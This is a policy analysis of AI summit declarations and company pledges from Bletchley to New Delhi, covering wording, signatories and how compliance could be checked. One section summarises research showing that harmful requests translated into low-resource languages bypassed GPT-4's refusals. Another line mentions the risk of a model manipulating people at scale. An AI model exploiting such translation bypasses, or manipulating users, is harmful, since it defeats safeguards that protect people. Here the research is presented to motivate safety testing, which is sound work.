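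| Platform for sharing lessons on social empowerment | Take note of the development of |
| Guiding principles for reskilling, and a playbook on workforce development | Take note of |
| Guiding principles on resilient, innovative and efficient AI | Recognize that they "would guide us" |
| Playbook on resilient AI infrastructure | Take note of |

The principles on resilient and efficient AI have the strongest wording, because governments accepted that these would guide them. The Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools and benchmarks, is the only initiative in the paragraph on security. The declaration also uses "recognize" for the Commons, but governments recognized only its "development", meaning that somebody was building it.

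The word "committed" occurs once, near the end, where the participants "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations" for the benefits of AI. This would fail Juricevic's test because it sets no target that anyone could reach or miss. The preamble's promise to work towards a shared understanding of how AI could serve humanity, "while respecting national sovereignty", has the same problem.

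The earlier declarations were stronger, but only somewhat. The Bletchley signatories did not "commit" to anything either. Their strongest verb was "resolve", which they used four times, including once to support the research network on frontier AI safety and once to intensify their cooperation on frontier risk. The UK government's text of the Seoul Declaration has several softer verbs. Leaders "support" safety institutes, "strive to promote" cooperation on safety research and "welcome" the plan for a network.

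The use of neutral verbs for safety promises also began before New Delhi. The leaders in Seoul "note" the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at that summit, and the Paris participants "note" them again the following February. Governments may prefer this verb for others' promises because they can't guarantee that those promises will be kept. In New Delhi, however, they use it for most of the work of their own intergovernmental groups.

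Bologa argues that the New Delhi text won such broad support because it created no firm expectations about testing, disclosure or liability. The text's verbs support this explanation. For example, signatories only took note of the charter on AI resources, so a government that disliked the charter could endorse the declaration without contradicting itself. But the Bletchley signatories, who included China, accepted stronger verbs and an explicit warning about catastrophic harm, so broad agreement does not always require language this weak.

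### How far to trust the counts

A word count gives a passing reference the same weight as an important sentence. The only use of "security" in the Bletchley Declaration refers to food security. Of the six safety words in the Paris statement, one is part of the Bletchley summit's name, two are in lists of desirable adjectives, and a fourth is in a list of topics for "global reflection" that also includes intellectual property. The fifth appears in praise for cooperation at the earlier summits, and the sixth in the phrase "Trust and Safety". None of the six comes with a new promise on frontier AI, so the fall from 12 to six understates how far the Paris statement moved away from safety.

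The choice of documents matters even more. Risk language appears to drop sharply between Bletchley and Seoul mostly because the leaders left the detail to their ministers. The leaders' declaration uses "risk" only four times, but a separate ministerial statement issued the next day uses it more than 20 times. That statement also uses "safe" or "safety" about 26 times, including once in "social safety nets", and has the summit's most detailed language on weapons and loss of control.

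The reference page *India AI Impact Summit 2026* overstates the decline in safety language between Seoul and Paris. It counts 82 uses of "safety" or "safe" for Bletchley, 38 for Seoul, six for Paris and none for New Delhi. The first two totals cover several documents from each summit, whereas the last two match the declarations alone. The page therefore reports an 84% drop between Seoul and Paris, but comparing only the declarations and adjusting for their length gives a drop of 57%. The page also records no use of "open" in New Delhi, although the declaration recommends "open-source AI applications".

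The texts also had different purposes. The Bletchley Declaration was mainly about risk, while the New Delhi declaration had to cover seven topics, some of which, such as skills and scientific research, gave little reason to discuss safety. This is a fair reason to expect a lower number in New Delhi, but it does not explain a zero, because safety was one of the seven topics and the word is missing from that paragraph too.

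The most serious objection is that "trusted" may now cover some of what "safe" used to cover, and there is good evidence for it. The "Working Group on Safe & Trusted AI" prepared this part of the summit. CeRAI's *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025), an announcement by a research centre at IIT Madras, a leading engineering university, describes an official event of the group, held to discuss how to put AI safety principles into practice. Bharadwaj reports that the group proposed an "AI Safety Commons", with shared resources for testing and evaluating AI systems in the Global South. The declaration has a "Trusted AI Commons" with a very similar description. This looks like the same project under another name, in which case some safety work went ahead without being called "safety".

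Balaraman Ravindran, the Indian co-chair of the group, has since disputed that India left frontier risks behind, in the podcast *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (2026). Bharadwaj makes the related argument that India broadened the earlier focus on safety to include the security implications of AI. The declaration gives this only weak support, since the participants did not describe any threats to security.

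There are also limits to how far "trusted" could replace "safe". Governments had used "trustworthy" since Bletchley, but always alongside "safe", so they evidently did not think one word covered both. The number of trust-related words rose only from four to five between Paris and New Delhi. Trust also depends partly on what people believe, so users may trust a dangerous product or refuse a safe one. A government that wants AI to spread quickly has an obvious reason to want people to trust it, but how much it cares about safety depends on how seriously it takes the danger.

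The declaration changed the heading "Safe and Trusted" to "Secure and Trusted", and similarly listed the working group on "Inclusion for Social Empowerment" under "Access for Social Empowerment". India had put inclusion at the centre of its summit and had no reason of its own to avoid the word, so its wish to move on from safety can hardly be the only reason for the missing vocabulary. Some words were probably dropped because other governments objected, or because India expected them to.

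### Whether the larger drop came in Paris or New Delhi

The raw count fell by six each time, from 12 to six in Paris and from six to zero in New Delhi. In Bharadwaj's figures, the Paris drop is slightly larger, at eight against six. It is also larger after adjusting for length, at 10 uses per 1,000 words against 7.5 in New Delhi. These differences are too small to support a firm conclusion, especially as two or three proper names could change them.

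The content of the declarations is a better guide, and it points more clearly to Paris as the turning point. Before Paris, the declarations had a term for frontier models and placed a special responsibility on their developers. Governments had also promised to support institutes or research on the safety of these models. The Paris statement has none of this. The only danger it states is to the integrity of information, and it mentions the earlier work on safety mainly to praise it. When India took over, little language on frontier risk remained.

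The New Delhi declaration moved further from safety than the Paris declaration in one respect that the numbers reflect. The Paris declaration still said that AI needed to be safe and that it carried at least one risk. It also called the Bletchley and Seoul summits "essential" to international cooperation on AI safety. The New Delhi declaration mentions neither summit.

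## Drafts and signatures: why the United States and Britain signed in New Delhi but not in Paris

The New Delhi declaration contains less about safety than the Paris statement, yet the United States and Britain signed it after refusing to sign in Paris a year earlier. Their reasons for refusing had seemed opposite, so it isn't obvious how one text could satisfy both.

### Two refusals in Paris

Press reports give the number of countries that signed the Paris statement as 58, 60 or 61. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) gives 58, which matches the numbered list of signatories that the policy website Digital Watch published with the statement. That list includes Estonia twice, so the real number is 57. China and India both signed. France also let other organizations sign, such as the AI company Hugging Face and the university Sciences Po.

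The American government declined to explain its refusal, the Law Gazette noted, but Vice President JD Vance had made its general view clear in a speech earlier that day. The Spectator's transcript, *Read: JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*, shows that he said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* also reports his warning that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".

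The Paris statement did not regulate anything, so a dislike of regulation can't fully explain why the US didn't sign it. The wording may have mattered more. Before the summit, Transformer's *Leaked*, a newsletter article about a draft of the statement, raised doubts about whether the Trump administration would sign a text so focused on "diversity", "inclusivity" and "sustainability". One expert told Transformer that if the Americans refused, Britain should strongly consider refusing too. The Independent's *AI communique did not reflect UK's stance on 'opportunity and security'* (2025) later mentioned reports that the US had questioned the wording.

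British ministers gave consistent reasons for not signing the Paris statement. In *Baroness Twycross to Lord Effingham*, a minister's letter to a fellow peer five months after the summit, Twycross (2025) wrote that the government "agreed with much" of the statement, but that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". In *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, Clark (2025) added that Britain had "worked hard" to agree the text with France but could not accept every part. Britain did sign separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity in Paris.

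Both objections fairly describe the Paris statement. The signatories reaffirmed their commitment to a UN dialogue on AI governance without saying what the dialogue should achieve, and they did not mention national security. But governments rarely refuse to sign a non-binding text merely because it is too thin. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC it was difficult to pinpoint what Britain disagreed with.

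Many people suspected that Britain was following Washington. Downing Street denied it, saying "This isn't about the US, this is about our own national interest". UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal to sign, partly because it would preserve opportunities to work closely with American partners. UKAI's reaction shows that some British companies saw an advantage in staying close to the US, but it doesn't show that ministers acted for that reason.

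### A text ready before the leaders arrived

There are few public records of the New Delhi negotiations. The best come from Brussels, where officials from EU governments circulate dated copies of the drafts during the negotiations. Those governments must agree before the European Commission can endorse a summit text on the EU's behalf.

The first of these papers, the Council of the EU's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026), dates from 15 January and was on a working party's agenda a week later. By 10 February officials had a "revised" draft, which they circulated as the Council's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). Three days later they circulated the same text as the version the Commission would endorse, in the Council's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026).

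That wording is almost identical to the declaration that India's Ministry of External Affairs published on 21 February. The published version corrects "complimentarily" to "complementarity", fixes a verb and makes a few changes to spelling and punctuation. The organisers also removed the drafts' blank for the number of participating countries instead of filling it in. The paragraph on "Secure and Trusted AI" was already complete by 10 February. Nothing of substance changed after that date, so the leaders who met on the 19th did not negotiate the text.

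The word "revised" implies at least one earlier draft, but none seems to be public. This is a serious gap, because any real bargaining must have happened before 10 February.

The Paris statement followed a similar timetable. EU governments discussed drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025 and received the final version on 4 February, six days before the summit, according to the Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025). The Trump administration took office on 20 January, with drafting well under way, and had about two weeks to influence the text, compared with a year before New Delhi. Timing may therefore explain some of the difference between the two summits. France had probably expected to negotiate its text with a different American government, while India knew which one it was dealing with.

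India was expected to publish the declaration on Friday 20 February but did not. That day the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, spoke of a "huge consensus" but would not give details. He said more than 70 signatories had agreed and he hoped to pass 80. "We are just trying to maximize the number," he said, according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026).

The drafts support Vaishnaw's explanation for the delay, though delays like this usually make people suspect a last-minute dispute over wording. The EU was also confident enough in the text to quote the declaration's opening line that Friday, in the European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026).

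### The renamed Commons and the missing "inclusivity"

The most detailed public account of what changed in the talks is *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) by DGA Group, a firm that advises companies on dealing with governments. It says that a proposed "AI Safety Commons" became the "Trusted AI Commons", the shared collection of testing tools, and that the final text omits the term "inclusivity", which had been a central theme of Modi's address. It adds that the EU endorsed the declaration while "reportedly" withholding support for some of its initiatives, which the EU thought duplicated work at the UN.

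Bharadwaj partly supports the first claim by giving the same original name for the Commons. Only DGA Group says the name changed during the negotiations. If that is right, it must have changed before 10 February, because the revised draft already uses "Trusted AI Commons". The working group on safety met in Chennai on 10 and 11 December, according to the reference page *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, so the name probably changed that winter.

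The second claim is correct, but it remains unclear whether the word was in an earlier draft. India certainly liked the idea. Perrigo's *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (2026) reported that government posters around Delhi declared that for India, AI stood for "ALL INCLUSIVE". Indian publicity also made the text sound more egalitarian than it is. According to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026), a news agency report, the signatories were committed to ensuring that AI's benefits are "equitably shared across humanity", but the declaration's wording is only "shared by humanity".

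The third claim is the hardest to verify. The Council's papers record no EU reservation, and the EU appears on the list of endorsers without a footnote. But the declaration's weak verbs would have allowed the EU to endorse it and still stay out of the initiatives. The preamble also includes a promise to work "in complementarity with existing international and other initiatives", the kind of phrase a government worried about duplication would want.

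### How much can be attributed to American pressure

DGA Group writes that some provisions "appear to have been softened under external pressure", but does not say who applied the pressure or how it knows. Readers may well assume it means the United States, and decent circumstantial evidence supports this.

The title of the Paris statement called for "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Neither adjective appears in the New Delhi declaration, even though "planet" was one of the summit's three themes. The participants in Paris also reaffirmed their commitment to the UN's dialogue on AI governance and wanted to avoid concentration in the AI market, where American companies are strongest. The New Delhi declaration mentions neither. In his speech in New Delhi, the head of the US delegation, Michael Kratsios, singled out the UN dialogue as a forum with "a general atmosphere of fear", and listed "climate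 or equity" among "ideological, risk-focused obsessions". India probably left these points out at least partly because Washington disliked them.

This does not show that American officials asked for any particular deletion. India could have anticipated their objections and removed the words first, and no negotiating record would show it. Other governments may also have objected. India had its own reasons for moving away from safety, which Krishnan had explained publicly two months before the summit, so it may have needed little persuading to rename the Commons. The removal of "inclusivity" is better evidence of outside influence, because India plainly liked the word.

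Documents show that the words are missing, that the working group first proposed a different name for the Commons, and that the US signed. American pressure likely explains at least some of the changes, but this is an inference.

### Eighty-six, 88, 89, 91 or 92

News reports give five different totals for the number of signatories to the New Delhi declaration. The totals differ mostly because some signatories joined late and some reports counted two international organisations as countries. These are the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency that finances farming projects in poor countries.

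| Total | What it includes |
|---|---|
| 86 | Countries only, on 21 February |
| 88 | The same 86 countries, the EU and IFAD |
| 89 | The 88, plus Bangladesh |
| 91 | The 89, plus Costa Rica and Guatemala |
| 92 | The 91, plus Colombia |

Vaishnaw gave the first figures, 86 countries and two organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). An Indian embassy's copy of the AI Impact Summit declaration lists 89 names. On 24 February, IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported the next three additions together, including Bangladesh. The foreign ministry's later list has 92 names, 90 of them countries. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) gives "89 countries and the EU", which is the total of 91 without IFAD.

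Fifty of the 57 countries that endorsed the Paris statement also endorsed the New Delhi declaration, as did 40 countries that had not endorsed the Paris statement. Besides the US and Britain, the newcomers include Russia, Saudi Arabia, Iran, Israel, Egypt, Ethiopia and most of India's neighbours. The number of African countries rose from seven to 12.

Seven countries on the Paris list are missing from the New Delhi one: Djibouti, Monaco, Nigeria, South Africa, Thailand, Uruguay and the Vatican. Nigeria and South Africa, two of Africa's largest economies, stand out because India had presented the summit as a meeting for the Global South. Nigeria had also co-chaired the working group on inclusion with India and Switzerland. Neither country seems to have explained its absence. They may have objected to the declaration, or a ministry may not have replied in time, since India was still adding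 names days after the summit. About 118 countries took part in the summit, according to The Week, so at least 28 of them did not endorse the declaration.

### China signed but hardly took part

China endorsed the declaration, as it had at Bletchley and in Paris, but it sent few people. Perrigo described it as "all but absent" and noted that the summit fell in the week of Chinese New Year. He also described China as India's "strategic adversary", which may partly explain the low attendance. The holiday would explain some of the absences, but a government that cared a great deal about the summit could still have sent a senior delegation.

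DGA Group found the absence of Chinese companies odd because Chinese laboratories dominate open models, and many delegates from developing countries were interested in these models, which they can download and adapt cheaply. The Americans, by contrast, sent a large delegation and made a sales pitch.

China signed, which shows that Beijing had no objection to the text. But so few Chinese officials were in New Delhi that the two leading AI powers had little opportunity to discuss frontier risk with each other at the summit.

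### What Kratsios rejected and what he offered

Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, spoke on 20 February, the day before India published the declaration listing the United States as a signatory. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), he welcomed the change in the summits' names from "safety" to "action" to "impact" and credited Vance with trying to refocus the conversation in Paris. But he was not sure the changes were "much more than cosmetic". He then repeated his government's position: "We totally reject global governance of AI."

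He gave several reasons. He said that governance has to be local because it should serve the needs of particular people, and that international bodies are bureaucratic and centralised. He argued that an obsession with risk becomes an excuse for such centralisation, and increases the danger that somebody will use AI for "tyrannical control". He also said that a focus on "speculative risks" protects established companies from competition and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. This last argument is close to Krishnan's, and it has some merit, because large companies can afford to comply with complicated rules more easily than small ones. But it has little bearing on whether the risks are real, and it does not apply well to testing that covers only the most powerful models, since only a few very rich companies build those.

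Kratsios thought that policy frameworks to "safeguard the public interest" were necessary for people to trust AI, and he supported national legislation to protect children and workers. The declaration similarly recognizes "appropriate policy frameworks" that promote the public interest, and it twice calls for respect for national sovereignty or national laws. The US could endorse all of this without contradicting his speech. *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, is more hopeful and suggests that the signature might reveal some openness to voluntary, non-binding cooperation. That is possible, but the signature is weak evidence of it because the US gave up nothing by signing.

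Most of the speech was an offer to sell American technology. Many countries at the summit wanted "AI sovereignty", meaning control over the AI they depend on. Kratsios redefined it as "owning and using best-in-class technology", arguing that no country could realistically build every component alone. He advised governments to adopt the best available components now, while their own companies catch up. He thought developing countries faced two extra obstacles, a lack of money and technical skill, and the American programmes addressed both.

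The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes the main US initiatives. A National Champions Initiative would include partner countries' own AI companies in American export packages. A new World Bank fund and several US agencies would help with financing, and a Tech Prosperity Corps, part of the Peace Corps, would send volunteers to help run AI in public services. The only item clearly connected to safety was a plan for American officials to develop security standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

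Kratsios said of American infrastructure, "They build it; it's yours." In the same speech, he reminded the audience that Trump had repealed a Biden-era rule that restricted AI exports and placed India in a "second tier". Buyers might hesitate because a later president could introduce a similar rule, and a country that depended on American chips would then have little say. Macron argued in his New Delhi speech against depending on a "totally U.S." or a "totally Chinese" model.

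### Pax Silica

Alongside the summit, on 20 February, India and the US issued a joint declaration promising a global approach to AI that is "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure AI supply chains. DGA Group lists the other signatories at that point as Australia, Greece, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and Britain.

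In November 2026 the US and nine partners, the same countries as before except Greece, went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. It aimed to prevent the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology, according to Combs's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* (2026) adds that it covers critical minerals, chip design and energy networks. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reported that the signatories planned five working groups but no immediate trade restrictions.

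The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily condemned the agreement in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), accusing the ten countries of building an "exclusive small circle" in the name of security and of "politicizing and blockading the AI supply chain". All of the ten except Qatar had endorsed the New Delhi declaration alongside China nine months earlier.

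Pax Silica shows that the Trump administration does not object to all international agreements on AI, since it is willing to join a group that it leads, that excludes China and that serves American industry. Pax Silica also shows that governments can use the word "security" very differently. In San Francisco, "security" meant keeping chips, minerals and technical knowledge out of the wrong hands. This overlaps with frontier risk, because stolen technology could help someone build dangerous systems, but it does not address risks from the signatories' own models.

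### Rare agreement, or agreement on very little

Vaishnaw told reporters that Modi's "human-centric AI vision" had "been accepted by the world". One would expect a host to say this, but the breadth of support was impressive. India brought together the US, China, Russia and the whole of the EU a year after France had failed to do so, and at a time when Washington was withdrawing from several international organisations. DGA Group criticised the text but still called the consensus significant. Even an agreement with little substance can be useful, because it keeps governments in the same process and gives the next host something to build on.

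By contrast, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, told AFP that the American signature showed the agenda was "AI-industry approved", and called the declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). Her description of the declaration is accurate, but her claim about the agenda goes too far. China, Cuba and the EU also signed, and a text acceptable to signatories with such different agendas is poor evidence of whose agenda it serves.

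Countries could also endorse the declaration while remaining deeply hostile to one another. The US, Israel and Iran all endorsed it, and on 28 February, a week after India published it, an Israeli airstrike killed Iran's supreme leader.

The better explanation for the US signature is that India removed from the text what had divided the parties. The text changed a great deal between the two summits, but the American position hardly did. Kratsios repeated Vance's argument and added a rejection of global governance. The new wording may not have been enough on its own, however. The US wanted to sell AI infrastructure to India and bring it into Pax Silica, and refusing to sign India's declaration in the same week would have been a damaging insult. It had much less to lose in Paris, where Vance was openly criticising Europe's approach to regulation.

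Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, doubts that wide support matters much. He told Perrigo that only the US and, to a lesser extent, China build frontier systems, so "you don't really need much of the rest of the world to weigh in". If he is right, a serious agreement between the two governments would matter more for diplomacy on frontier AI risks than 90 signatures.

Britain's decision to sign is harder to explain. It had refused the Paris statement because it wanted more clarity on global governance and a tougher treatment of national security. The New Delhi declaration leaves out global governance and reduces security to "potential security aspects", so by the standards Twycross set out in 2025, Britain should have refused again. Before the summit, the deputy prime minister, David Lammy, called for "baking in robust and fair safety standards" (Deccan Herald,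 *Delhi summit 'important moment' to unlock full benefits of AI*, 2026), but the declaration contains no such standards.

The British government does not seem to have said publicly why it signed. It may have decided that a text silent on governance was better than one vague about it, or that it would gain nothing by offending India. It may also have found signing easier once the United States had agreed to sign, which would cast some doubt on Downing Street's denial in 2025. The public record does not show which of these reasons mattered most, but it rules out the simplest explanation, that India had fixed what Britain disliked about the Paris text.

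## What AI companies promised in Seoul and in New Delhi

AI companies made promises separately from governments at two of the summits. In Seoul in 2024, they accepted limits on what they would build or release. In New Delhi in 2026, they agreed to publish findings on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. At least seven companies took part both times: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

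The New Delhi pledges did not cancel the earlier ones. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute noted after the Paris summit that the Seoul commitments still applied to the companies that had made them, but that their future was uncertain as the summits turned to other subjects.

### A promise to stop

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day of the Seoul summit. Besides the seven above, they were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, France's Mistral AI, China's Zhipu, and the American companies IBM, Inflection AI and xAI. The British government added more names on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, and the total reached 20. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported a significant increase in Chinese companies on the list.

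Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, setting out which model capabilities would be too dangerous without safeguards and what the company will do if a model has them. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), held in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, describes how such a framework should work. The company assesses a model's risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It sets thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, explains how it chose them and gives examples. It also describes the safeguards that will keep the risk below those thresholds.

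Suppose a company decides that none of its models may give a novice serious help with making a biological weapon. It tests each new model for this ability before release. If a model has it, the company can train the model to refuse such requests, filter its answers and protect it from theft, and then judge how much risk remains. If the risk still exceeds the threshold, the company has promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

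It was remarkable that competing companies signed this, but each company sets its own threshold. The text recommends input from "trusted actors", including governments "as appropriate", and sets no minimum standard. Two companies could therefore set very different thresholds and both comply. A company could also comply by judging its own safeguards good enough, even if an outside expert might disagree. The main protection against this is a sentence near the end saying that it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached.

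The companies also promised to be open about all this, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree that outweighed the benefit to society. They would share more sensitive details with trusted parties such as their "home governments", those of the countries where they have their headquarters. This gave the US government a possible route to information about most of the leading models, while India, Kenya and other countries where people would use those models had no similar claim.

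In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but said that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, also welcomed them and hoped they would lay the foundation for regulation in individual countries. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, which signed the commitments, did not put catastrophic risk first. He was pleased that the industry was paying more attention to misinformation, data security and bias, and wanted companies to concentrate on the problems most likely to occur.

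### Usage data and more languages

Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February 2026. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), he introduced "two significant commitments" and then read out four, the last three of which were versions of the same promise about languages. He called 12 company leaders to the stage by their first names, and Modi joined them.

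Under the usage-data pledge, companies will analyse how customers use their AI systems, at work and elsewhere, and publish the results in anonymous, aggregated form. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* explains that this should give governments evidence about AI's effects on jobs, skills and productivity.

The language pledge is to strengthen testing of AI systems in different languages and cultural settings, especially in the Global South. Digital Watch's *Global South at the heart of India AI plan* adds that this includes developing datasets and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for languages that have few of them. Companies can still choose their own tools and testing methods, according to Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*.

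IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes* lists the text among the summit's official results, but accounts of who signed it differ. Singh counts 13 companies. *The Big Picture* (2026), a summary by the consultancy The Asia Group, names 11, seven of which had also signed in Seoul. The other four are the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. None of the 11 is Chinese, whereas the Chinese company Zhipu was one of the original signatories in Seoul.

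Ravindran, the chair of the working group on safety, has said that two companies declined to sign and that this "unfortunately sidetracked" the process. He did not name them or give their reasons in his podcast with Singh, and nobody else seems to have done so publicly. Gusain (2026), writing for Firstpost, lists Apple, Perplexity and xAI as notable absentees, but absence from the summit does not show which companies declined to sign.

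Ravindran also said the organisers kept the commitments "lightweight" in what they required companies to guarantee. He still values them because he thinks governments can't make good policy about something they haven't measured. A labour ministry that wants to know which jobs will change, for instance, first needs to know which workers use AI and for what. He considers job losses a safety issue too, because he doesn't think AI is ready to do people's work unsupervised.

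This is a good argument for collecting usage data, but such data would reveal little about frontier risk because aggregated figures show common uses, and the dangers that worried the Bletchley delegates are rare. One person seeking help with a weapon would not show up in averages taken over millions of people writing emails and code. Companies would need to look for such cases separately, and publishing averages does not commit them to do so.

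### How anyone would know if a company broke its promise

| | Seoul, 2024 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What companies promised | To publish a safety framework, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not develop or deploy a model that exceeds them | To publish anonymised findings on AI use, and to improve testing across languages and cultures |
| Deadline | The Paris summit, for the frameworks | The next summit, for the usage findings |
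| How a breach would show | Easily if there is no framework, but hardly at all if a company misjudges or hides a risk | Easily if a company publishes no usage findings, but hardly at all for language testing |
| Who checks | Mainly the company, with outside evaluators and governments "as appropriate" | Mainly the company, which may report through an existing international questionnaire |
| What follows a breach | Criticism, but no penalty | Criticism, but no penalty |

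In both cases, the promise to publish something is the easiest to check. Anyone can see whether a company has put a safety framework on its website, and in 2027 anyone will be able to see whether it has published usage findings. Outsiders can't easily check the more important Seoul promise, to stop if a model is too dangerous, because the evidence would be in the company's own test results. Governments could see those results only if the company shared them or the law required it. The promise not to develop a dangerous model is even harder to check than the promise not to release one, because the public may never learn that the model exists.

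The language pledge has a different weakness, which is that a clear breach is almost impossible. Companies promised to strengthen their testing without specifying the number of languages, the subjects or the standard a model should reach, so a company that added one test in Tamil could say it had kept its word.

The Asia Group expects companies to report their progress through channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, which began as a G7 project and which companies use to describe how they manage AI risks. The framework launched on 7 February 2025, and the first answers, from 19 companies, appeared that April, according to the *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The OECD publishes the answers in full under the companies' names, so competitors and journalists can compare them and point out anything false. But companies take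 part voluntarily and write the answers themselves, and the OECD warns that taking part does not mean they comply with any other framework. The questionnaire takes about three to four hours to complete, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. That is short enough to encourage small companies to join, but far too short for a serious inspection.

The two sets of promises differ most in how much a company could lose by keeping them. A company that kept its Seoul promises might have to abandon a model it had spent a fortune on, while its competitors released theirs. Keeping the New Delhi promises takes some staff time and perhaps causes a little embarrassment. It may even bring in business, because companies that want Indian customers have to make their products work in Indian languages anyway. Because companies could lose more by keeping the Seoul promises,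 those promises are more valuable if kept, but companies also have more reason to break them.

### When language testing is safety work

DGA Group says the language pledge ensures that "safety testing extends to multilingual AI capabilities". Other accounts don't go that far. Vaishnaw said the aim was for AI to work "effectively across languages and across countries", which is mainly about quality. The two aims overlap, but a company could achieve one without the other.

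Language matters for safety because developers teach models to refuse dangerous requests by showing them examples of such requests with the right response, mostly in English or a few other widely used languages. The model also learns some Zulu or Telugu from the rest of its training data, so it may understand a dangerous request in one of these languages well enough to answer it but not have learned to refuse it. A developer that tests only in English will not notice this problem.

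In 2023, Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach of Brown University showed that translating harmful requests could get past GPT-4's safeguards. For *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, they used a public translation service to put 520 harmful English requests into languages with little training data, including Zulu and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 gave useful help with 79% of the requests in at least one of these languages, compared with fewer than 1% in English. An attacker needed no technical skill and did not have to know the language.

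GPT-4 is now an old model, and these figures don't show how current models behave. But the problem had not disappeared by 2025, when members of the international network of safety institutes ran a joint test led by Singapore. They gave two models that anyone can download more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. Their report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, found that the strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. Researchers often use one AI model to grade another's answers, and the report found that this is less reliable in some languages than in others. A company that translates its English tests therefore can't rely on automated grading alone and needs people who speak each language to check the results.

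A pledge to test in more languages could thus close a gap in the Seoul commitments, which contain nothing about language. A safety framework is of limited use if its safeguards fail when somebody writes in Hausa. Users can also be harmed without anyone intending it, for example when a health chatbot that gives good advice in English gives dangerous advice in Bengali. For hundreds of millions of people in the Global South, this is probably a more familiar danger than a biological attack.

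The pledge becomes safety work only if companies use it to test refusals and other safeguards, as well as fluency and accuracy, and nothing in the public descriptions requires this. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) lists both New Delhi promises under the heading "A pair of safety commitments", which gives them too much credit. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan it was a good sign "that there were any commitments at all" and hoped they would lead to binding international agreements.

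### Which companies published safety frameworks

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, keeps a list of published frameworks called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which had 12 entries in December 2025. Ten came from original Seoul signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other two came from companies that signed later, Nvidia and the American start-up Magic.

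Ten months after the deadline, six of the original 16 companies were not on the list: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Some of them may not have needed to write a framework, since the commitments cover only the most capable systems and they may not build any, but then it is unclear why they signed. Zhipu's absence matters more, because its signature had allowed the organisers to present the commitments as an agreement that included China.

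Ten of the 16 companies published frameworks, a respectable result for a promise that nobody could enforce. The ten include the American companies with the most powerful models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit or published them around the same time, so those can't be credited entirely to the summit. The summit probably had more influence on the later frameworks from companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and G42, which had a public deadline to meet.

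A company can rewrite its framework after publishing it. The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they explain why in public. METR's list shows that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all updated their frameworks by December 2025. Some changes made the frameworks broader; Google DeepMind, for example, added the risk that a model could manipulate people on a large scale.

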